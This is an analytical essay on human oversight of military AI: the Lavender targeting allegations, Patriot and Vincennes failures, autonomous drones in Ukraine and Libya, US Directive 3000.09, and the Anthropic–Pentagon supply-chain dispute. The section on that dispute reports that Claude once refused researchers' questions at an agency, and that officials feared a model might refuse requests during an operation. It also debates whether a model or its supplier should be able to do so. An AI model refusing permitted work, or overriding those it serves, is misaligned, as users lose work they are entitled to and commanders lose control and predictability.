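The best-known recent allegations about human approval concern Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, is based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to the officers, Lavender is a program that learns the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they match. At its peak it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 per cent were correct. From then on, the officers said, the army expected them to treat Lavender's results more or less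 as orders, without looking at the intelligence behind them.

They said that for junior militants, the only check on a person's identity was whether the target was a man, because the two groups have no women in their armed wings. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said this check took about 20 seconds a name and that he had "zero added value" as a human. Officers still had to consider how many civilians a strike would kill. Two of Abraham's sources said the army at first allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

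The check could not have caught what B. described as the most common mistake. A man on the list would give his phone to a son, a brother or another man, and the army would bomb whoever had it. Hearing a different man would not have alerted the reviewer, as a woman's voice might have.

The Israeli military rejected much of this in a statement to Abraham and in a longer one that the British newspaper The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The military's account differs from Abraham's on nearly every important point.

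| | Officers quoted by Abraham | Israeli military |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores people as likely militants | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| The names | Up to 37,000 people marked as potential targets | Not a list of militants whom the army may attack |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to confirm that the target is a man | An analyst must examine each target independently |
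| Errors | About 10 per cent | No figure |

Nobody seriously disputes that Lavender exists. UPI (2024) reported that four days after the article came out, an Israeli military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, publicly defended using it to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. The military also said that it has no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham obtained a recording of. In it, the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. The lecture therefore supports the officers' account of what the technology does, but not their claim that it was used carelessly.

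The rest is still allegation. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, pointed out that nobody can fully do so unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. RUSI still thought the evidence suggested that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, making soldiers more likely to mistake civilians for fighters.

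Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the original reports of officers having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required under their own rules. They cite one 2024 article for this and don't discuss the evidence. The figure of 20 seconds comes from a single officer, so it may not be the army's average.

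### 206 hours or 6,167 hours

If B.'s figure of 20 seconds a name is right, reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, it would take 6,167 hours. Working 12 hours a day, 13 analysts could do that in 40 days, and 100 could do it in a little over five. A large army at war could surely have found that many analysts.

One of Abraham's sources, who defended the practice, said it was not worth having an officer spend time checking a junior militant, and that in war you had to accept the machine's margin of error. Ten minutes might also have been too short. Before the war, officers had to cross-check evidence that a person was a senior member of Hamas, a long process they could manage only because the list had a few dozen names.

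An error rate of 10 per cent would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, but this figure is rough because it rests on a small sample. If the sample had 300 names, for example, the true rate could easily have been anywhere between 7 and 13 per cent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people. The error rate may also have changed during the war. B. said that on days when there were too few targets, the army lowered the score at which a person qualified. The people added this way resembled known militants less closely, so the share of mistakes among them was probably higher than in the sample.

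The Patriot crew had a minute because a real missile would have reached them in about that time. A list of names creates no such deadline. Abraham describes other software that alerted officers when a marked man came home. They might then have had to act quickly, but they could have checked who he was days earlier. If the officers' account is accurate, they hurried because their superiors kept demanding more targets. Automation bias would then be only a small part of the explanation, because their commanders had told them to accept what the machine produced. +972 Magazine's follow-up, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, makes a similar point in its title.

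### When people overrule a machine that is right

More human control does not always prevent mistakes. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead. Researchers call the tendency to reject good advice from a machine "algorithm aversion".

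*Machine Failing* (2024) gives a different explanation, tracing the Vincennes and Patriot accidents partly to how the American military buys and develops software. Both explanations can be right, since a frightened crew is more likely to reject correct information if the software presents it badly. The article also describes a 2017 collision that killed ten sailors on another American warship, the John McCain. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

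People also make such mistakes without a computer's classification. In a third incident in Iraq in 2003, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. B., despite his complaints, told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Anger and grief can indeed distort a soldier's judgment. But a machine without those emotions can still apply a bad rule, and B. himself said that people kept moving the threshold to get more targets.

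Sometimes an operator has no time to approve each shot. If 20 missiles arrive within two minutes, the operator has six seconds for each. Hawley, a strong critic of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that such an attack requires it. A crew that trusted the system too little could be overwhelmed. The useful human decision then comes earlier, when someone looks at what is flying in the area and decides whether to switch on the automatic mode, and for how long.

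Most targeting leaves more time than that, and AI can free up still more. Kahn and colleagues describe the American military's Maven Smart System, which helps staff identify targets. A unit of 20 people using it matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran in 2026, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that had once taken hours or days. If a target now takes ten minutes to prepare instead of five hours, an analyst could spend another half-hour trying to prove the machine wrong and still finish more than four hours sooner. But armies may not use any of the saved time this way, and a unit of 20 has far fewer people who might notice a mistake than one of 2,000.

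### What makes a veto work better

Some evidence suggests that training helps. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets were less likely to trust the algorithm too much or too little. This may be because West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat.

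The comparison between the cadets and the public is not a strong test of training, as Kahn and colleagues largely acknowledge. The cadets were volunteers, fewer than half of those invited took part, and none of them was under fire. The two groups also took the test at different times. Horowitz and Kahn had published their first results by June 2023, so the public took it at least 22 months before the cadets did. In that time many people learned to use chatbots and found that AI can be confidently wrong. Some of the difference may come from this rather than from training at West Point.

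After 2003 the Army began to teach Patriot crews that the system could be mistaken and how to question its classifications, and added accidents like those in Iraq to their exercises. Hawley thought in 2017 that this was still too little. The courses were not much longer than before, and the Army moved operators to other jobs before they became good at this one. In operational tests, crews still made the same kinds of mistakes when something happened that they had not rehearsed. He recommends giving trainees hard cases in which the machine can't be trusted, and letting them learn from experience when to trust it.

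Better equipment may help more than better training, because the crew that shot down the Tornado could have done little with scepticism alone. The head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command, who reviewed the British investigation, recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of identification failure and a check between each aircraft and a controller after take-off. Either would probably have alerted someone that the Tornado was not answering. Hawley would also like more points at which an operator can influence an engagement, since Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing. An equivalent change for a list like Lavender's would be to show the reviewer the original intelligence, and anything that suggests the person is a civilian, before the score.

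Armies could also measure how well their reviewers catch mistakes. A commander could slip 50 names that are known to be wrong into a batch of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers reject, while making sure that nobody attacks those 50 people. The human check is worth having if they reject 45, but if they reject two, it is a formality, and the army should either give the reviewers more time and information or stop describing their approval as a safeguard.

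## Drones that attack without a radio link: Libya and Ukraine

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight as long as the signal reaches it. Drone pilots in Ukraine often can't abort an attack, because the enemy jams their radio link. Russia and Ukraine have both responded by letting software fly the last part of the route, and if the link fails at that stage, nobody can call the drone back.

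### How jamming takes control away from the pilot

The most common attack drones on the Ukrainian front are small FPV ("first-person view") aircraft, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. The video and the pilot's commands travel by radio. A jammer can cut this link by broadcasting powerful noise on the same frequencies, and a drone that loses its link usually drifts off course or crashes.

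Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, has studied these drones for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Her first study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025), draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers. It lists other reasons why pilots lose control. Hills and buildings block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers sometimes disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even when the link works, it can lag by two or three seconds, which is too long if the target is a fast-moving vehicle.

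Terminal guidance gets around much of this. The software steers a drone onto its target during the last part of the flight, with or without a link to the operator. *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese report from VTC News, describes how two Ukrainians, Lipa and Bober, used it against a warehouse near the border village of Borysivka. Two other pilots had already attacked with ordinary drones and lost them to jamming. Lipa flew a semi-autonomous model called Bumblebee. Bober checked the camera picture against a digital map and confirmed the target, then Lipa flipped a switch that handed control to the software. The drone lost contact with both men as it neared the ground but kept going and hit the outer wall. A second drone filmed the explosion, but nobody knows whether the attack hurt any Russian soldiers.

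A programmer could make a drone break off its attack whenever it loses its radio link. That would keep a person in control, but it would also give the enemy a kill switch, because jamming the link would stop any attack. OpenAI could make pausing the default for suspicious agents, but an army under fire has much stronger reasons to make its drones continue by default.

### When a person can still call off the attack

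People often describe all these drones as autonomous, but how long a person can still stop one depends on what the software does.

| Type of attack | What people decide | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot locks on and software finishes the flight | The particular target | At lock-on, or later if the link holds |
| Software recognises a kind of target, such as a tank | Whether to approve each find, or only which kinds to look for | At approval, or later if the link holds; at launch if nobody has to approve |
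| A drone searches an area with no pilot | The area and the kinds of target | Before launch, unless the drone can still receive an order |

With target lock, the period without human control is short. In one widely used Ukrainian system, the pilot can still make small corrections after lock-on if the radio link works, according to CSIS. A drone that locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 90 kilometres an hour arrives 40 seconds later. In that time, a civilian car could drive up or the targeted soldiers could surrender.

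Automatic recognition can make the pilot's approval a weaker safeguard. Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* quotes a remark praising software that detects a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it at all. This is useful in battle, but a pilot who approves a target that only the software can detect has to rely on its identification, much as the Patriot crew did when it shot down the Tornado.

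A drone that searches an area by itself is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, since it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People can still limit the risk by choosing where to send it. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and attacked air bases. According to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, which relays a Business Insider article, Ukraine said that drones that lost their signal had followed a planned route using AI, and that their warheads armed themselves when they detected a target. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. Software that looks for parked bombers on a military airfield has few chances to mistake a civilian for a target, but it would be far more dangerous if it were looking for vans in a town.

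Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who is now an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all the systems now in use have a human in the loop to a significant degree. A person does choose the target, but if the radio link fails after lock-on, that person cannot redirect or stop the drone for the rest of the attack.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Reports that an autonomous weapon had attacked people first drew wide attention in 2021, and they concerned Libya. A United Nations panel of experts monitors sanctions on Libya, including an arms embargo. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes how, in spring 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back those of Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in the east. The government forces' weapons included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area before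 it attacks.

The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

This statement is about how the weapons were programmed. The Panel does not describe any attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target. The word "or" leaves open which weapon hit which convoy, and the Panel also says the drones "remotely engaged" the troops, which might mean people were controlling them.

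This passage also does not attribute a death to the Kargu-2. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but apparently among Haftar's air defence systems, and it attributes them to the larger armed drones and the autonomous weapons together. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis published by West Point, both note that the Panel did not specify whether anyone had died.

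The date of the attack is also uncertain. Many articles place it in March 2020, but the Tripoli government only announced its offensive on 27 March, and the Panel says the pursuit of the convoys came afterwards. The Panel lists 27 May as the date it identified the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya. The Independent reported that the drone might have been in use since January.

According to The Independent, the manufacturer, STM, had advertised that the Kargu used machine learning to select and engage targets and that 20 of the drones could work together. However, operators can also fly it by hand, according to KPBS (2021), an American broadcaster. STM's advertising therefore supports the Panel's description of the drone's abilities, but it can't show how anyone used it in Libya. The wreckage might not show this either, because a drone with both modes carries a radio whichever mode the operator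 chose.

The Libyan case is good evidence that a drone sold as able to attack by itself had reached a civil war by 2020, but weak evidence that such a drone killed anyone without a human making the decision.

### How well terminal guidance works in Ukraine

There is far more information about Ukraine, but most of the figures come from people who fly or sell the drones.

| Figure | Source |
|---|---|
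| 10 to 15 per cent of ordinary FPV missions succeed, or 30 to 50 per cent with very skilled pilots | Ukrainian operators interviewed by CSIS |
| Autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 to 70–80 per cent | Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies interviewed by CSIS |
| Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built that year | CSIS; the total is close to one given by Ukraine's defence minister |
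| Bumblebee had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025 | The manufacturer's documents, according to VTC News |

Breaking Defense (2025) and others described the improvement as three- or fourfold, the phrase CSIS used, but the percentages work out higher, at between three and a half and eight times. An army needs on average almost seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent hit rate, and fewer than one and a half at 75 per cent.

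These figures aren't measurements from a trial, and the companies had an interest in high numbers. They also include as successes any strikes within a "reasonable radius", even if the drone misses the part of a tank it must hit to destroy it. Much of the gain probably comes from helping average pilots. Guidance that succeeds 75 per cent of the time is still a large improvement on a very skilled pilot who succeeds 40 per cent of the time, though not quite twice as good. Soldiers can learn to use the software in a day or less.

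The share of drones with terminal guidance has surely risen since 2024, but neither army seems to have published a figure for 2026. UNIAN says that many Ukrainian drones now have target lock. VTC News says that a great many drones are still under full human control and that these cause most of the casualties. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Jack" calls the current stage "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. The software can track a target or guide the final approach, but it doesn't run the whole mission.

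### A Russian drone with no radio for its pilot

When Bondar's first study appeared, she said that nobody had yet deployed "killer robots" in Ukraine (Nover, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). A year later she had partly changed her mind. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), she concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, and has kept developing it in combat although it has caused civilian casualties.

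Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone, but they did find a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. Bondar also cites the drones' behaviour at the front, where they flew despite jamming that should have stopped them, chose targets independently and seemed to coordinate in groups by recognising markings painted on one another. The Ukrainian outlet Frontliner goes further in *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* and says that the V2U can coordinate dozens of drones.

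The missing parts are much better evidence than anything published about the Kargu-2. If a drone cannot receive commands, nobody can steer it or call it back. But this doesn't prove that it chooses its own targets, since a missile with fixed coordinates doesn't need a radio either. To argue that it does, Bondar relies on the onboard computer and on observations from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in showing Russia as reckless, so "likely" is a fair word.

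In June 2026 Bondar and her colleague Matt Mande wrote in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that nobody had fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", though Russia had come closest with the V2U. The same paper calls the V2U fully autonomous. Both statements can be true if they use different standards. Bondar and Mande use end-to-end autonomy to mean that a drone receives a goal, plans its own route and works out how to strike. The American definition of an autonomous weapon requires only that it select and engage targets without further intervention. A fairly crude drone can meet the American standard, which is the one that matters for whether a person can stop an attack.

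Some Russian claims deserve less trust. In 2021 the drone maker Kronshtadt presented a plan for an aircraft that would command a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no public evidence that Kronshtadt had put such a swarm into service, and the Ukrainian soldiers she asked couldn't confirm that it had. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

Russia also studies the drones Ukraine uses. Two Russian technical reports on a captured Bumblebee, described by VTC News, noted the prototype's many limitations but concluded that the technology would be effective and spread. If each side copies what works for the other, neither is likely to give up terminal guidance unilaterally. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* ("The development can no longer be stopped", October 2026) discusses whether jamming may stop working altogether.

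### The military case for autonomy

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, and CSIS found that Ukraine's armed forces want above all to take people out of direct combat. An FPV drone attack still needs three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to strike. The crew may be some distance from the target, but the enemy hunts for them. If one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine, as CSIS reports, the crew finish sooner and the enemy has less time to find them.

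Bondar and Mande make the same argument about richer countries. Losing a drone doesn't require a rescue, but when Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two-person crew involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

Better accuracy could also protect some civilians. A drone that loses its link comes down somewhere with its explosives on board, perhaps on a house. Terminal guidance should make such accidents less common, if the pilot locked on to the right target.

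The argument is especially persuasive for defence against other drones. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Iranian-designed Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities, or about 170 a day. A defender who needs a trained pilot for every interceptor will run short of pilots. A Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, plans sentry drones that would watch the sky above a trench and take off by themselves to ram an approaching FPV drone. The target would be an unmanned machine, and nobody in the trench would have time to approve each launch. Such a system must still recognise friendly aircraft, as the loss of the Tornado showed.

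However, autonomy might not favour the defender overall. *Swords and Shields*, an article in a Georgetown University journal, describes the balance between attack and defence as unclear, because armed forces are also developing swarms of cheap drones to overwhelm air defences. If the swarms come first, defenders will need autonomous weapons partly because attackers have them.

### The case against

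Software can recognise an object without being able to determine whether attacking it is lawful. The software in one Ukrainian kit can distinguish infantry, cars, minivans and tanks, according to CSIS. But those categories don't show whether a minivan is carrying soldiers or a family, and "infantry" includes people who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the laws of war protect. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* that the software compares the camera's picture with stored examples but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

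CSIS is somewhat inconsistent about how error-prone the software is. It says that AI can identify decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists both among the main problems for target recognition, along with fog, darkness and dense towns. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises, so the error rate in an attack may be quite different from the rate in testing.

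Mistakes are also harder to notice without a link. At Borysivka a second drone happened to be filming. If nobody is watching and the drone sends no pictures, its owners may never learn that it hit the wrong car, and the software will make the same mistake next time. An expert quoted by UNN worries that a drone flying a long distance alone could make an error and become a threat to civilians or its own side. He expects operators to remain necessary for years.

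Nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link, but a commander can still forbid the next launch, as the halt to Patriot launches in 2003 showed. By the interviewees' figures, though, an army in Ukraine that gave up autonomous navigation would need about five times as many drones for the same number of hits, and it would expose more of its pilots to attack. An army can come to depend on an AI system like this, as a hospital can, but an army also has an enemy that will take advantage of any pause.

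The technology will probably spread to armed groups as well. Ukrainian developers build on open-source software, and one company's guidance module costs $50 to $100. Bondar reports that more than half of the 705 AI-related components identified in Russian drones came from American companies, despite sanctions. If sanctions can't keep commercial chips from Russia, they are unlikely to keep them from a well-funded militia. In Libya, the UN Panel listed Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2 as a violation of the arms embargo and called the embargo "totally ineffective".

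Ukrainian firms encrypt their software, and one system needs a code before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use its targeting function. These measures protect particular products, but they don't prevent somebody else from building similar ones with public software.

### Keeping the pilot connected by cable

Both armies also have a way to beat jamming without handing the attack to software. Some of their drones unwind a thin fibre-optic cable as they fly. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, and radio jammers have no effect on it. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away if a civilian appears.

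Jamming alone doesn't force an army to remove human control, because a pilot can steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, leaving the pilot without control. But where the distance is short and civilians are nearby, a cable lets the pilot call off the attack, which no one can do with terminal guidance once the link has failed.

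Controlling drones by cable doesn't ease the shortage of soldiers, because each drone still needs its own pilot. UNIAN reports that Ukraine hopes one person will eventually be able to direct many drones at once. Someone responsible for 20 drones could not watch every final approach, even if all the links worked.

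## The Pentagon, Anthropic and the American rule on autonomous weapons

The American armed forces may use weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The conditions are in Directive 3000.09, a policy that the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) wrote for itself. In early 2026 Anthropic insisted on a stricter limit, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk but kept using Claude in the war against Iran.

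### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text, replaced a 2012 version. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive sets out how even a fully autonomous weapon can win approval, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgement beforehand, by deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. The word "appropriate" leaves open how much judgement is enough. The department kept the wording in 2023, which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised as a missed chance to clarify it. CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank, said a change would have been very significant because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around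 the phrase.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Among other things, the officials check that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new review.

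| Weapon | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|
| A pilot picks out one vehicle and software steers the drone onto it | No, because a person selected the target |
| A supervised system shoots down missiles attacking a base or a crewed ship | No, if the attack is very fast or comes in large numbers |
| A drone searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes |
| A drone can attack either under a pilot's control or by itself | Yes, unless its autonomous use is exempt |

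By this standard, a Ukrainian drone with target lock would be semi-autonomous and need no senior approval, even though nobody can call it back if the link fails. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt too, because it defends bases against fast missiles and an operator can intervene.

All these weapons, including the exempt ones, must undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. For weapons that go through senior review, the tests must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which might have helped the Patriot battalion on 2 April 2003. The department tolerates some risk, but wants unintended attacks to be acceptably rare while the weapon still does its job.

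The directive also requires a weapon to stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for rocket launchers in a five-kilometre square for 20 minutes. If the wind carries it out of the square, or the 20 minutes run out, it has to stop or ask an operator. But if the enemy jams its link after ten minutes, the directive does not by itself require it to turn back, and it can keep searching within those limits.

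In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. DefenseScoop (2026), an American defence news site, reports that the department has said little about which weapons have gone through them.

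The directive excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. A language model that summarises intelligence for planners would probably fall outside it, even if the planners used the summary to choose targets. The directive therefore settles little about how the armed forces may use a model like Claude.

### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days, until 3 September, to do so and required him to review the policy every year after that. It isn't clear whether he met the deadline. No new version seems to have become public by December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy.

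A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and their allies. He asked what Hegseth would do to limit the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a smaller change, an update to the definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

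The Pentagon had already revised a related document, its doctrine on choosing targets, which it approved in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop who starts each action. In the future systems it describes, AI would start the action and a human would monitor it, which would put the human on the loop instead. The doctrine also says that faster warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. It warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them.

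When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may well describe current practice, but it is stricter than the directive requires, and officials could abandon it without breaking any published rule.

The pressure to deploy such weapons is growing. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robots to all the armed forces (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). About two months later, an internal memo gave its planners near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

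### The uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later talks about how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic asked for assurances on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while the department wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic rejected Hegseth's request to drop its restrictions, and on 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk.

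The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful purposes" would have included the weapons that Anthropic objected to, because Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons if they pass its tests and reviews. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress or a supplier.

The two sides disagree about how far Anthropic's restrictions went. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the restrictions as limited. A supplier with terms as broad as Michael described would be of little use to an army, yet the armed forces used Claude to support operations against Iran.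 Anthropic may have had broad standard terms but been willing to relax most of them for the Pentagon, which would make both descriptions partly true. Michael is hardly a neutral witness, and his office is also one of the three that must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A company that accepts "all lawful purposes" has to rely on the law and the Pentagon's own policies to prevent uses it dislikes. Even a contract that cites Directive 3000.09 would offer limited protection unless it specified the 2023 text, because the Pentagon could weaken the directive later.

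### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
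| Position in late 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. In her view, officials acted out of "a desire to make a public example" of the company. In Washington, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and they saw no connection with its public statements on AI safety. Both courts worked from the same facts and record, so the wording of the two laws can't explain their disagreement about motive.

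The Washington judges held that the supply-chain law covers a product that might fail when the armed forces need it, whatever the supplier's intentions. They did not think Anthropic was hostile. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials feared that soldiers could die if the model refused requests during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

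This evidence seems thin for such a serious measure. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the training could constrain military operations. This could happen with any language model, since its developer can't predict every answer, but the Pentagon could test for it before relying on a model. The court also agreed that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law requires before a designation, but called the error harmless.

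On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It claimed that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In November a Trump-aligned think tank supported the Pentagon, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

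That argument is hard to accept because, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out, the ruling may let the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against any American company whose restrictions get in its way. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of December 2026, there is no public sign of a decision.

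### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument is that decisions about how the country fights belong to the president and Congress, whom voters choose. Nobody elected Anthropic's managers, and they don't answer to the public if a battle goes badly. Commanders also need to know in advance what a tool will do. If a company could withdraw it, or a model could refuse an order, mid-operation, the company would in effect share command of the armed forces. NSPM-11 similarly promises to safeguard "the constitutional chain of command".

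The first argument for the supplier is about reliability. A developer has tested its model more thoroughly than anyone else and may know that it makes mistakes that would be unacceptable in a weapon. Suppose a model identifies military vehicles correctly 98 per cent of the time. If a drone force uses it to attack 500 targets with nobody checking, about ten of the attacks will hit something other than a military vehicle. A reviewer who caught half of the errors would prevent about five of those mistaken attacks. A developer could reasonably sell the model for use with a reviewer and refuse to sell it for use without one. Military users sometimes ignore warnings about a system's limits, as the Army did with Hawley's paper on Patriot's automatic mode 11 years before the accidents in Iraq.

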